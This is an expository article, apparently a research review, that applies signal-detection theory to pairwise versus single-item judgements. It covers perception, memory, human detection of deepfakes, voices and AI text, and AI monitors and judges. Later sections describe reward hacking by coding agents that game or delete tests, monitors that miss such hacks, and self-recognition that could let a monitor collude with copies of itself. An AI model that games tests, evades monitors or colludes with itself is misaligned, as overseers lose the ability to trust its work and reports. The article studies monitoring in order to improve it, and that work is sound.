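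The control also answers the objection that the yes-or-no task might be harder for any observer because it required watching two places, and noise from either could cause a false alarm. The monkey faced the same difficulty on the healthy side, where the gap did not appear.

A threshold that varies from trial to trial lowers the measured sensitivity on single items, unlike one that is merely too high. Azzopardi and Cowey suggested that their patient's threshold varied in this way. Phillips (2020), who argues that blindsight is poor conscious vision combined with unusual thresholds, uses this variation to explain the gap. Michel and Lau reply that the patient's threshold would then have to vary for static targets but not for moving ones. They think it was steadier for moving targets because the patient was sometimes aware of movement and so had something to base a threshold on. They accept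 that he might instead have had more practice with movement in everyday life, but they know of no evidence for this.

The dispute is important for theories of consciousness but much less so for predicting performance on single items, because an unstable threshold and a loss of sensitivity cause the same errors. Under either explanation, the √2 formula would have overestimated how well this patient detected static targets.

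A gap between two tasks sometimes has a simpler explanation. Balsdon and Clifford (2018), in *Visual processing*, showed digits to five practised observers and covered each digit with a mask after a few hundredths of a second. In separate blocks, the observers said whether a digit had appeared, whether it was greater than five, or whether its shape was round or straight. Their measured sensitivity differed between these tasks, but a model in which the observer either sees the digit or guesses, and uses the same evidence in every task, could explain the results.

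### Recognition memory

Memory researchers have compared the two tests for decades. In a typical experiment, people study a list of words, then either say whether each word they are shown was on the list or pick the studied word from a pair containing one studied and one new word. Jang, Wixted and Huber (2009), in *Testing Signal-Detection Models of Yes/No and Two-Alternative Forced-Choice Recognition Memory*, note that people reliably do better on the pairs and argue that a good theory of memory should predict how much better.

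The √2 formula is not quite right here because familiarity varies more among old words than among new ones. Jang and colleagues instead use a rule that gives the same pair scores as the earlier formula for curves of unequal width, Φ(μ/√(1 + σ²)). In that formula, μ is how much more familiar the average old word is than the average new one, and σ is the standard deviation of the old words' familiarity, both measured in standard deviations of the new words.

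The difference can be substantial. Kellen, Singmann and colleagues (2018), in *Assumption Violations in Forced-Choice Recognition Judgments*, fitted this model to 63 people who had taken both tests. On average, the old words were 1.64 standard deviations more familiar than the new ones and varied 1.5 times as much. Someone with exactly these values would get 82% of pairs right. Now suppose that an experimenter has only this person's yes-or-no answers, calculates d′ in the ordinary way and applies the √2. The prediction depends on how cautious the person was:

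| New words called old | Old words called old | d′ from these two rates | Pair score that √2 predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 32% | 1.87 | 91% |
| 20% | 70% | 1.37 | 83% |
| 50% | 86% | 1.09 | 78% |

The person's memory is the same in every row, but the prediction is nearly right with a moderate threshold and nine points too high with a very strict one. Michel and Lau warn of the same problem in vision research, where some reported violations of the √2 rule may have arisen only because experimenters measured d′ at a single threshold and assumed the curves were equally wide.

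Some researchers disagree that wider curves are the answer. Kroll, Yonelinas, Dobbins and Frederick (2002), in *Separating sensitivity from response bias*, concluded that the traditional detection model distorts estimates of accuracy. They preferred two-process models, in which people sometimes recollect an old word outright and otherwise judge it by its familiarity. According to Jang and colleagues, a model of this kind correctly predicted forced-choice scores from yes-or-no data, and the model with equally wide curves did less well. But Smith and Duncan (2004) objected that the equal-width model was the wrong comparison. In their data, each person's d′, estimated from yes-or-no answers using curves of unequal width, explained 66% of the variation in d′ on the forced-choice test. The two-process model's familiarity estimate explained 31%, and its recollection estimate explained less than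 1%.

Jang and colleagues thought this comparison was unfair too, because a model with fewer quantities to estimate gives steadier estimates even if it is wrong. They therefore fitted each model to both tests at once, with a penalty for flexibility. They had first checked on simulated data that this method picks out the model that generated the data. The model with unequal widths again performed best. Kellen and colleagues later showed that this model could predict the pattern of forced-choice answers, including how confident people were, from the old/new answers alone.

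### Judging one item and ignoring the other

All of these predictions assume that people compare the two words. Kellen and colleagues describe several findings that suggest otherwise. In 1984 Hockley showed people one word above another and found that they were faster and more accurate when the old word was on top. Jou and colleagues found a similar advantage for the left-hand word in 2016. A year later Starns, Chen and Staub tracked people's eyes and found that a considerable share of answers came before the person had looked at the right-hand word. For those answers, people seem to have judged whether the left-hand word was old and answered "left" if it was.

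Someone who always did this would gain nothing from seeing a pair. Their score would equal their accuracy on single items, so an observer who should get 90% of pairs right would get 82%.

To find out how common the habit of judging only the left-hand word is, Kellen and colleagues added it to their model. They used data from two earlier experiments in which people studied 280 words and were then tested on a mix of single words and pairs. By the best estimate, more than half of the 63 participants never judged the left-hand word alone, and the model without the habit gave a better account of 87% of participants. Simulations showed that the method would almost certainly have detected the habit if everyone had followed it on a fifth of the pairs. People were also no more accurate when the old word was on the left (77% correct) than when it was on the right (79%).

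Layout may explain the disagreement. In their eye-tracking study, Starns and colleagues put the words at opposite edges of the screen, which makes it tempting to skip the second one. A reviewer comparing two long programs would have far more reason to skip the second.

### Lures that resemble the studied items

Holdstock and colleagues reported in 2002 that brain damage can impair yes-or-no recognition but spare forced choice when the new items closely resemble the old ones. The model of matched pairs gives one possible reason. If a patient has studied a picture of an apple, a very similar apple will look familiar too. When the two pictures appear side by side, their shared familiarity cancels out, but when the new apple appears alone, the patient may well mistake it for the old one.

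Another explanation is that people reject a similar item by recalling the original. If they remember that the apple they studied had a leaf, they know that an apple without one is new. *Declines in Representational Quality and Strategic Retrieval Processes* tested whether success on yes-or-no tests depends mainly on this strategy and whether the strategy deteriorates with age. If ageing resembled this kind of brain damage, older people should fall further behind on yes-or-no tests than on forced choice. Both age groups had a higher d′ on forced choice, but the older group was behind by the same amount on both tests. *Executive function and high ambiguity perceptual discrimination contribute to individual differences* reports the same result in a larger sample, although the size of the forced-choice advantage seemed to depend on which test people took first.

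The larger study also gives enough numbers to check the √2 prediction. The younger adults recognised 80% of the old items and wrongly accepted 35% of the new ones, which gives a d′ of 1.23 and a predicted forced-choice score of 81%. They scored 84%. Some of the three-point difference could come from calculating d′ from group averages, which tends to underestimate it. So for healthy people, testing in pairs raised scores at most slightly more than the √2 predicts.

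### How far to trust the √2

For healthy observers who compare two unmatched items, the √2 usually gives a reasonable estimate of d′ on single items. When it fails, the direction depends on the cause:

| What goes wrong | Single-item d′ estimated from the pair score |
|---|---|
| Observers favour one interval, or guess when undecided | Slightly too low |
| Observers judge one item and ignore the other | Too low |
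| The two items in a pair resemble each other | Too high |
| The threshold wobbles when observers judge single items | Too high |
| A patient with blindsight looks for static targets | Too high |
| Bad items vary more than good ones | Too low for strict thresholds, too high for lax ones |

The errors that make the estimate too low come mostly from how people take the forced-choice test. A tester can reduce them by shuffling the order, allowing "can't decide" and making sure people look at both items. Better test-taking doesn't reduce the errors that make the estimate too high, because those come from how the tester built the pairs or from difficulties that arise only with single items.

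The last row of the table can matter a lot at a strict threshold. In the memory example, the √2 formula predicts from the 82% pair score that the person will recognise 15% of old words at a 1% false-positive rate, but the person actually recognises 32%.

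## How much worse do people do when they judge synthetic media one item at a time?

People score roughly 7 to 15 percentage points lower when they judge synthetic media (images, videos, recordings and texts that AI has made or altered) one item at a time than when they judge pairs, if the fakes are moderately hard to spot. The gap nearly disappears when the fakes are very easy or almost impossible to spot. Synthetic media are a more practical test of the theory than faint lights and word lists, because people already have to decide whether a video or a phone call is genuine, usually with nothing to compare it with.

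### Deepfake videos

In *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds*, Groh, Epstein and colleagues (2021) ran one experiment with pairs of videos and another with single videos. Both used ten-second clips from a contest for detection software. The clips showed unknown actors, some with faces that AI had altered. The winning program, which the researchers call the leading model, had correctly classified 65% of the contest's 4,000 test videos.

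| | Experiment 1: pairs | Experiment 2: single videos |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5,524 website visitors | 304 paid participants and 9,188 website visitors |
| Videos | 56 fakes, each beside its original | 25 fakes and 25 real videos |
| Feedback | The right answer after each pair | The leading model's estimate after each video |
| People's accuracy | About 80% | 66% (paid), 69% (visitors) |
| Leading model's accuracy | 65%, on the 4,000 test videos | 80%, on the same 50 videos |
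| People who beat the model | 82% of those who saw at least ten pairs | 13% of paid participants, 27% to 37% of visitors |

The 80% average for pairs comes from Groh's interview with Vitak in *Are You Better Than a Machine at Spotting a Deepfake?* The pairs varied a lot in difficulty. More than 83% of people chose correctly on half of them, but most people chose the wrong video on three.

People lose their advantage over the model when they see one video at a time (last row of the table), but much of that reversal comes from the model's score rising from 65% to 80%. The first comparison was also unfair to the model, because people chose between two videos while the model classified videos singly. On the 50 videos of the second experiment, the model was right about 40, wrong about three and undecided on seven. Its AUROC was 0.957, so it would have ranked the fake above the real video in about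 96% of random pairs.

The drop in people's own scores is also hard to interpret because it depends on which groups are compared. Website visitors took the pair test in the first experiment, so the fairest comparison is with website visitors in the second, who got 69% right, or 72% if they judged at least ten videos. That is a drop of 8 to 11 points. The drop is 14 points if the first experiment's visitors are compared with the second's paid participants.

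The videos weren't comparable either. For the pairs, Groh and colleagues chose fakes that their own detector had missed and excluded those with obvious flickering. For the second experiment, they drew videos at random, and paid participants were 24 points more accurate when a face flickered. The fakes in the pairs were therefore probably harder to spot, so comparing the two experiments would understate the advantage of pairs. Feedback probably made little difference, since people didn't measurably improve over their first ten pairs.

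By the √2 rule, the format alone could account for the whole drop. In the second experiment, visitors flagged 68% of fakes and 22% of real videos, leaving out undecided answers and videos that the researchers had deliberately distorted. That is 73% correct and a d′ of 1.22, from which the rule predicts 81% correct on random pairs. But in the paired test each fake appeared beside its own original, which should have helped people more than a random pair would. The harder fakes may have cancelled out this extra help.

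The more recent *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) avoids the problem of different videos. It had 200 people rate single videos on a five-step scale. Half of them saw videos from a standard benchmark and got 74% right, with an AUROC of 0.82. The other half saw home recordings made on personal devices and got 78% right, with an AUROC of 0.85. AUROC is the expected score on random pairs of one real and one fake video, so the same ratings score 7 or 8 points higher when the tester uses them to rank pairs than when the tester applies a threshold to each video. People also beat the software on single videos, where 95 detectors averaged 61% on the benchmark and 54% on the home recordings.

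### Fake voices

*Warning* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023) is the cleanest test of the format. It randomly assigned 529 people to hear either 20 single speech clips or 20 pairs. Each pair contained a recording of a woman reading a sentence in English or Mandarin and a synthetic version of the same sentence in her voice. Participants got no feedback, and those who heard single clips didn't know what share was fake.

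People judged 70% of single clips and 86% of pairs correctly. This 15-point gap (before rounding) is almost twice the largest the √2 rule allows. With single clips, people flagged 73% of the fakes and 32% of the real recordings, which gives a d′ of 1.07 and a predicted score of 78% on random pairs. The single-clip AUROC, 0.74 to 0.76, implies a slightly lower score. So about half of the gap is the ordinary advantage of choosing between two items, and the rest probably comes from using the same voice and sentence in both clips. In the matched-pair model, a correlation of about 0.5 would produce the observed score if listening for differences between the two clips added nothing.

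Mai and colleagues call the pair test unrealistic because even someone who knows the supposed caller is unlikely to have a genuine recording of that person saying the same words. Having a pair raised listeners' scores, weighted by their confidence in each answer, by about 30 points, while hearing five labelled fakes beforehand raised them by about 4.

### Answers from ChatGPT

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?*, found a similar gap for text. They tested eight experts, all frequent users of ChatGPT, on HC3, a collection of human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions. In one test, the experts saw a question with both answers and had to pick ChatGPT's. In another, they saw a question with one answer and had to say whether ChatGPT had written it. They scored 90% on pairs and 81% on single answers in English, and 93% and 86% in Chinese.

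These totals are very close to what the √2 rule predicts, but the results for different kinds of English question are not:

| Source of the questions | Pairs | Single answers | Single-answer score that √2 predicts from pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit ("explain like I'm five") | 97% | 94% | 91% |
| General knowledge | 98% | 78% | 93% |
| Computer science terms on Wikipedia | 97% | 61% | 91% |
| Medicine | 97% | 97% | 91% |
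| Finance | 79% | 73% | 72% |
| All | 90% | 81% | 82% |

The experts could nearly always tell ChatGPT's explanation of a computing term from Wikipedia's when they saw both, but they did little better than chance when they saw only one. This is probably because Wikipedia's formal style resembles ChatGPT's, so a judge needs both answers to notice the differences. The experts could identify the source of medical answers without a comparison. The close agreement in the bottom row therefore comes partly from averaging large and small gaps.

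The samples were also small, with two to five judges and about 30 questions for each source. Guo and colleagues describe their scores as the proportion of ChatGPT's answers that judges detected. If the single-answer scores count only ChatGPT's answers, they are true-positive rates, which a judge can raise by saying "ChatGPT" more often.

### Are laboratory tests too easy?

*As Good as a Coin Toss*, published in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, argues more broadly that many laboratory results in this field are hard to generalise because people don't encounter synthetic media under test conditions. Its examples of these conditions include two-alternative forced choice, instant feedback, unlimited time and telling participants what percentage of the items is synthetic.

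The study asked 1,276 people to classify images, audio clips and videos with and without sound, in online surveys that imitated a news feed. They were right 51.2% of the time. Videos with sound were the easiest, at 54.5%, and images the hardest, at 49.4%. People correctly identified 65% of the authentic items but only 39% of those with synthetic content, so they tended to assume items were real.

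Forced choice and feedback can't explain most of the difference between this result and earlier ones, though the criticism of forced choice is fair. As in the news-feed study, Mai and colleagues gave some listeners single clips, with no feedback and no stated share of fakes. Those listeners got 70% right, compared with 54% for audio in the news-feed study. Mai and colleagues used an older speech synthesiser. Some clips in the news-feed study were in languages the listener didn't speak, which lowered accuracy by about three points.

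Scores on single items vary widely even for still images. In Pavão's *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), 165 people averaged 54% on deliberately difficult pictures. In the human data that *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) re-analyses, people also saw one picture at a time but got 85% right. That 31-point gap is about twice the one Mai and colleagues found between single clips and pairs. Readers can therefore learn little about the effect of the format by comparing a 70% score on single items in one study with an 85% score on pairs in another, unless the fakes are equally hard.

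People may also do worse when they don't expect fakes. *Diverse Misinformation* (2022) found that people who had no warning to look for deepfakes spotted them with 51% accuracy, and compares this with the 66% that Groh's paid participants scored on single videos. These figures come from separate studies, so the warning may not account for all 15 points. But even in a single-item test, people are usually told that some items are fake, which they may not suspect when scrolling through a news feed.

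### Near chance and near perfection

The format matters most when people can perceive some difference between real and fake but can't rely on it. If they perceive almost no difference, seeing a second item helps them little. In the news-feed study, the scores for authentic and synthetic items imply a d′ of about 0.1, which would give 53% correct on random pairs under the √2 rule.

An experiment with AI-generated faces comes close to testing this prediction. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested some people with single faces and others with pairs. Each pair had one real and one synthetic face, of the same apparent gender and ethnicity but not of the same person. Untrained participants from an online panel picked the synthetic face in only 42% of pairs, which is worse than chance, because synthetic faces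 often looked more real to them than real ones.

Having a pair made almost no difference, because the participants' d′ and threshold imply that they classified about 41% of single faces correctly. The published figure for single faces is 31%, which makes pairs seem to help, but that figure is the true-positive rate. Pairs also didn't help trained "super-recognisers", who have exceptional face-recognition skills. They did better than chance, getting about 64% right in both formats, but the √2 rule predicts 70% for pairs. People who judge one face and ignore the other would be expected to get this result, but Gray and colleagues didn't test whether the super-recognisers did so.

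A pair test can also produce near-chance scores because the two items hardly differ. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, asked 21 people to write opinion pieces about remote work with a chatbot available, and warned roughly half of them that a detection tool would scan their writing. 251 judges then saw pairs of pieces, one by a warned writer and one by an unwarned writer, and chose which one a human had written. They picked the warned writer's piece in 54% of 1,999 comparisons.

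This isn't a normal accuracy score, because both writers had access to the chatbot and neither piece was designated as the human one. Most writers in both groups had pasted in at least one of the chatbot's replies nearly word for word. One warned writer never sent the chatbot a message, and judges chose that writer's two pieces as human 72% and 76% of the time. Without this writer, the preference for warned writers falls to 52%. The judges could use the comparison when the two pieces differed noticeably, but in most pairs they had very little to go on.

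At the other extreme, some judges do so well on single items that a pair could hardly improve their score. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), five people who often write with AI judged 300 articles, half of them AI-generated. Each AI article had a human counterpart with the same title, but the judges saw the articles one at a time, in random order, and didn't know about the pairing. They received no training or feedback. Their majority vote was wrong about one article, a better result than most of the software detectors got.

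Voting explains part of this success. Individually, the five judges averaged about 91% correct, so the √2 rule still predicts a gain of about 6 points on random pairs. One judge missed all 30 articles that an advanced OpenAI model had written and disguised to look human, but the other four caught nearly all of them and outvoted that judge. Experience mattered too. Four people who rarely or never used AI for writing judged 60 of the articles and flagged 57% of the AI-generated ones and 52% of the human ones.

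## Do AI models also judge better when they can compare?

AI models usually score higher when they can compare items, but the gain varies a lot from model to model, and the √2 rule often predicts it badly. Three other things can widen the gap between pairwise and single-item scores. A model may have a badly placed threshold, which hurts it only on single items. The second item may also give the model information it would otherwise lack, or make a superficial cue, such as length, easier to use. The cause matters in practice because operators can move a monitor's threshold but usually can't supply a second item.

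### Reward hacking, alone and in clusters

Reward hacking means gaming the tests that score a program instead of doing the task, for instance by deleting a check that the program fails. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduced TRACE, a benchmark that measures how well AI monitors detect it. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 invented the benchmark's trajectories, which are step-by-step records of a coding agent working for a user. Three software engineers checked them and rejected about a fifth, leaving 517. The coding agent behaves properly in 249 of these and games the tests in the other 268. Each monitor read the trajectories one at a time or in clusters of 5 or 10, of which 25%, 50% or 90% were benign.

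The best monitor, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, scored 45% on single trajectories and 63% on clusters. Deshpande and colleagues call this score the Detection Rate, and at one point they describe GPT-5.2 as detecting 63% of all hacks. By their own definition, however, it is a macro F1 score, not a true-positive rate. F1 combines precision, P, with the true-positive rate, T:

F1 = 2PT/(P + T).

Macro F1 is the average of two such scores, one for finding the hacks and one for finding the benign trajectories.

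The rise in GPT-5.2's macro F1 from 45% to 63% doesn't mean that it caught an additional 18% of the hacks. If the single trajectories had the same mix of hacks and benign trajectories as the whole collection, a monitor that flags nothing would score 33%, and one that flags at random half the time would score 50%. GPT-5.2's 45% is lower than the random monitor's score, but it could still be a useful monitor, because one that catches one hack in eight and never raises a false alarm would also score 45%. The score also depends on the mix: if 90% of the trajectories were benign, a monitor that flags nothing would score 47%.

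Claude Opus 4.5 had perfect precision on single trajectories but a very low true-positive rate. Its score was below 37%, so with the same mix it caught at most about 4% of the hacks. Its score rose by 34 points in clusters of ten, the largest gain of any model.

This pattern suggests a very high threshold, and moving the threshold could account for the whole gain. A monitor with a d′ of 1.1 that flags 4% of hacks and 0.2% of benign trajectories has a macro F1 of about 37%. With the same d′ and the best threshold, its macro F1 would be about 71%, also a gain of 34 points. The monitor could therefore improve this much by flagging more trajectories as hacks, without using any information from the other trajectories.

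That doesn't prove that Opus changed its threshold, since better evidence could raise the score just as much. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies detection theory to AI overseers, gives the same warning about accuracy. Deshpande and colleagues attribute Opus's missed hacks to an inability to compare trajectories, but that is hard to reconcile with Opus gaining the most from clusters. Some of the mistakes they describe across models seem more likely to come from a strict definition of a hack. The monitors often noticed bad code but attributed it to poor engineering, or excused it because the user in the trajectory had accepted it.

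Judging a cluster differs from a forced choice because the monitor must give a verdict on every trajectory and isn't told how many are hacks, or whether any are. But the instruction to compare the trajectories and identify "outliers" hints that there are some hacks and that they are in the minority. Deshpande and colleagues publish only one detection prompt. If they also used it for single trajectories, the monitor had to look for an outlier in a cluster of one, which could have made it more likely to answer "benign".

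A second score, the Match Rate, measures whether the monitor identifies the right kind of hack. It rose sharply from single trajectories to clusters of five, and much less from five to ten. Deshpande and colleagues define it only for hacks that the monitor has detected, so a lower threshold alone shouldn't raise it. The rise is the best sign in TRACE that monitors learn something from the comparison, but it is shaky because the paper gives GPT-5.2 a Match Rate of 61% on single trajectories in one place and puts every model between 35% and 41% in another. The Match Rate also rose with the share of benign trajectories. That could mean monitors need benign examples to compare with, or that the instruction to find outliers misleads them when most of the cluster contains hacks.

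### Recognising their own writing

Opus 4.5 may also have been lenient because it had written the trajectories itself. Researchers have studied whether models can recognise their own writing, partly because a monitor that recognises its own output might favour or even collude with a copy of itself. These experiments are useful here because they often test the same model on both pairs and single texts.

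An early study, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), tested whether GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 could recognize their own summaries of news articles. All three did worse with one summary than with two. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to 21 models and four kinds of task, including conversation and programming. In the pair test, a model received a request with two answers and had to pick its own. In the single test, it received one answer and had to decide whether it had written it, having been told that half of the answers were its own.

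Models tend to claim whichever text they think is better, so a strong model looks good at recognising itself when the other author is weak. St. Amand and colleagues therefore estimated how each model would do against an author of equal ability, using ratings from a website where people vote for the better of two answers. The table shows these estimates for some of the models, with the √2 prediction added:

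| Model | Pairs | Single texts | Single-text score that √2 predicts from pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all models | 60% | 54% | 57% |
| Qwen 3.0 80B | 78% | 51% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75% | 51% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 72% | 62% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53% | 60% | 52% |

The √2 factor accounts for about half of the average gap, much as it did for human listeners judging fake voices. But the gap varies widely by model. Qwen and Gemini lose nearly all of their apparent ability when they see only one text, while GPT-4.1 does better with one text than with two.

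Because some models gave the same answer to almost every text, St. Amand and colleagues averaged each model's accuracy on its own texts and on other models' texts, so that a model that always says "no" gets 50%. This keeps such a model from scoring well, but it doesn't correct for a bad threshold, which can give a low score to a model that is able to recognise its own texts. If Qwen had a d′ of 1.1, as its pair score implies, but claimed only 3% of its own texts and almost none of the others, it would still score 51%. So its single-text score could mean that it can't recognise its own writing without a comparison, or that it hardly ever says "yes". Confidence ratings would help distinguish the two.

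### Models that almost always say "no"

Panickssery and colleagues did record confidence. GPT-4 gave an average probability of only 4% to having written its own summaries, and 1% to having written the human ones. A threshold of 50% would classify nearly every summary as not GPT-4's, but a much lower threshold might separate some of its own summaries from the human ones. A lower threshold wouldn't help with summaries by Llama 2, because GPT-4 gave those a higher average, 20%, than its own. Llama 2 gave every source an average between 71% and 73%, so there was almost no difference for a threshold to detect.

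There is a newer and clearer case in Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*. In a pilot study, four commercial models judged German chat messages, some by students and some by AI. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had written the AI messages. With each of five prompts, every model called at most 16% of the AI messages AI-written. Their confidence ratings, however, were very different:

| Model | AUROC of its confidence ratings, depending on the prompt |
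|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.69 to 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.63 to 0.76 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.53 to 0.73 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.20 to 0.34 |

Opus 4.6 ranked the messages fairly well, and very well with the best prompt, so its yes-or-no answers were poor mainly because of its threshold. Those answers alone would have made it look as bad as GPT-5.4-mini, which no change of threshold would fix. GPT-5.4-mini's AUROC is below 0.5, so it tended to rate human messages as more AI-like than AI messages. Laubrock points out that a bias towards answering "human" applies to all texts alike and so can't reverse their order.

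Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, are more pessimistic about self-recognition. They gave ten models 1,000 short texts and 1,000 longer ones, with each model having written 10% of them, and asked each model whether it had written each text. Always answering "no" would be right 90% of the time, but the models averaged 82% on the short texts and 72% on the longer ones. Four models, including GPT-5, almost never recognised their own writing. One of GPT-5's explanations was that "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea". The lowest score, 11%, is about what a model would get by claiming every text.

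The models that claimed too many texts clearly did badly, but the ones that answered "no" may have had some ability that this test couldn't detect. Consider an ideal judge with a d′ of 1 that knows only 10% of the texts are its own and maximises its accuracy. It claims fewer than 5% of its own texts and is right 90.1% of the time, hardly better than always answering "no". So a near-zero true-positive rate and a score of about 90% are weak evidence that a model can't recognise itself. Bai and colleagues' other test, in which the models had to name the author from a list of all ten, provides stronger evidence against self-recognition. The models were right only 10% to 11% of the time, because they attributed nearly everything to the GPT and Claude families.

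A tester can avoid the threshold by ranking a model's answers. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) did this in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*. They showed the model one text at a time and recorded the probability it gave to answering "yes". They then counted how often this probability was higher for a text by the model than for one by a human. This share ranged from 52% to 66% across four sets of texts.

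These are forced-choice scores, although they look like accuracies on single texts. The tester computed them afterwards, in the same way as an AUROC. A model that gave its own text a 3% chance and the human text 2% would count as correct, even though its answer for each text alone would have been "no". For the best of the four sets, the √2 rule converts 66% to about 61% accuracy on single texts, but only if the threshold is right.

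### Information that doesn't reach the answer

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Surgery*, counted the answers models actually gave. They tested small versions of Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek on single texts, using questions from HC3, the collection Guo and colleagues had used with human experts. The texts came from the model being tested, the other models, ChatGPT and humans. Qwen averaged 39% correct, and Llama and DeepSeek each averaged 49%.

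Zhou and colleagues then looked at the activations in each model's last layer, just before it answers. Using texts whose author they knew, they found 64 directions that best captured the activations for the model's own texts, and another 64 for texts by someone else. They classified each new text by which set captured more of its activation, then pushed the activation towards "yes" or "no" so that the model's answer matched the classification. Accuracy rose to 83% for Qwen, 66% for Llama and 88% for DeepSeek.

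The activations therefore contain information about authorship that is missing from the models' answers, similar to how blindsight patients can locate things they say they can't see. Zhou and colleagues think the information gets lost when the model turns its activations into a word. If so, a model that scores low on single texts may still have the information, and a monitor that reads activations might do much better than one that asks the model.

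But the readout's success doesn't show that the model can recognize its own texts, because the readout learned from labelled examples that the model didn't have. Any consistent difference between two sets of texts, such as vocabulary, will leave a trace in the activations of a model that reads them, and the readout can learn from the labels which set that trace indicates. Laubrock found that simple classifiers that count words and short phrases, with no language model involved, could also separate human from AI texts well, so a readout's success is partly due to differences in the texts themselves.

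Laubrock's main experiment compared six open models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Probes separated human from AI texts well. The models' own answers did not, and often put the texts in the wrong order. On average, post-training lowered the d′ of the answers by 0.34, so it did more than shift their threshold. (For another task, judging whether statements containing a "not" are true, post-training had the opposite effect and repaired several models' answers.)

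Training a model on correctly labelled texts can also make its answers worse on some other kinds of text. When Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to a model's training, its answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but reversed on chat messages, where they followed a probe trained on news. A readout that works on one kind of text may therefore be confidently wrong about another.

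### AI judges that score or compare answers

Companies and researchers often use AI models to judge the quality of other models' answers, either by comparing two answers or by scoring each one separately. With separate scores, the tester usually picks the answer that scored higher. Neither format then needs a threshold, so a misplaced threshold can't cause the difference in results. This makes studies of these judges better evidence about the effect of the comparison itself.

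*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected 5,352 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer to programming tasks. Judges did better when they saw both answers than when they scored each on its own. This is partly because separate scores often tie, since a judge can't easily express slight doubt on a scale of one to five. A judge that sees both answers can also check where they differ.

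*CriterAlign* (2026) reports a similar gain for predicting which of two programs people will prefer. Judges that scored each program separately against a list of criteria were right at most 55.0% of the time. The same method reached 61.8% when the judge applied the criteria to both programs together. This gain may not carry over to monitoring, because whether a program has a backdoor doesn't depend on the program it is compared with, while people's preferences depend on how they weigh one program's strengths against the other's.

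### Cues that a pair amplifies

A judge that sees two items also responds to differences that have nothing to do with the question. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers that an AI judge had rejected, making them sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing the facts. The judge switched its preference to the rewritten answer in 35% of cases when it compared the two answers directly, but in only 9% when it scored them separately.

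Separate scores could be more stable because they are too coarse to register small changes. To test this, Tripathi and colleagues used answers that broke one or more formatting instructions. Both methods usually ranked the answer that followed the instructions higher. But when the researchers made the other answer more assertive, direct comparisons became much less accurate, especially if that answer broke only one or two instructions. Separate scores stayed accurate, so they were responding to the broken instructions and not to the style.

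Direct comparison also makes judges pick a winner when neither answer is better. When both answers followed every instruction and differed only in style, the judges gave them identical scores in 85% to 93% of cases. In direct comparisons, they declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, even though they were allowed to.

Length works the same way in self-recognition. Ackerman and Panickssery noticed that their model usually wrote longer texts than humans and used this to pick its own text from a pair. When they trimmed all the texts to the same length, the model could still tell its writing from a human's, though usually less well, but it largely lost the ability to tell it from other chat models' writing. In one set, where the human texts were longer, trimming improved its score. Length is a better cue in a pair than alone, because a reader who sees only one summary has to guess how long a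 summary of that article would normally be.

Length may still be a legitimate cue, though. Before its chat training, the same model also responded to differences in length, but it labeled the longer text as someone else's. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that the chat model had learned something true about its own style. Length would still be useless for telling the model's texts from those of an author who writes equally long ones.

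Quality is a similar cue. St. Amand and colleagues found that the models' choices of which text was their own closely tracked which text they judged better, especially when they compared two texts rather than judging one alone. The models were nearly always right when the other author was much weaker, but often did worse than chance when it was stronger. A pair score can therefore be high or low for reasons largely unrelated to recognising authorship.

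The order of the items can also matter more than their content. Panickssery and colleagues swapped the two summaries and found that GPT-4 reversed its answer in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2 in 89%. Testing both orders stops a preference for one position from inflating the score, but the score is still too low, as it is for people with interval bias. Jiang and colleagues tested each pair in both orders for the same reason and found that order alone could substantially change a judge's accuracy.

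In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models to compare the same 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts disagreed with the judge's own majority, and for one pair 56% did. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer in 72% of the pairs. Yet when the judges scored the answers separately, the average scores differed by only 0.2 to 0.4 points out of ten. The comparisons had no right answers, so they don't measure accuracy, but they show that a judge can name a winner when it has almost no evidence for one, and that you can't tell from a single verdict how easily it could have gone the other way.

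## What happens to a detector's usefulness when bad items are rare?

When bad items are rare, most of the items that even a good detector flags are harmless. The tests described so far contained many bad items, often half. In everyday use, only one transcript in a thousand might be bad, so a monitor that occasionally flags good transcripts by mistake would still flag far more good transcripts than bad ones.

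### From error rates to precision

Call the base rate b, the true-positive rate T and the false-positive rate F. Among all items, a share bT is bad and flagged, and a share (1 − b)F is good and flagged. Precision is the bad share of everything flagged, so

precision = bT/(bT + (1 − b)F).

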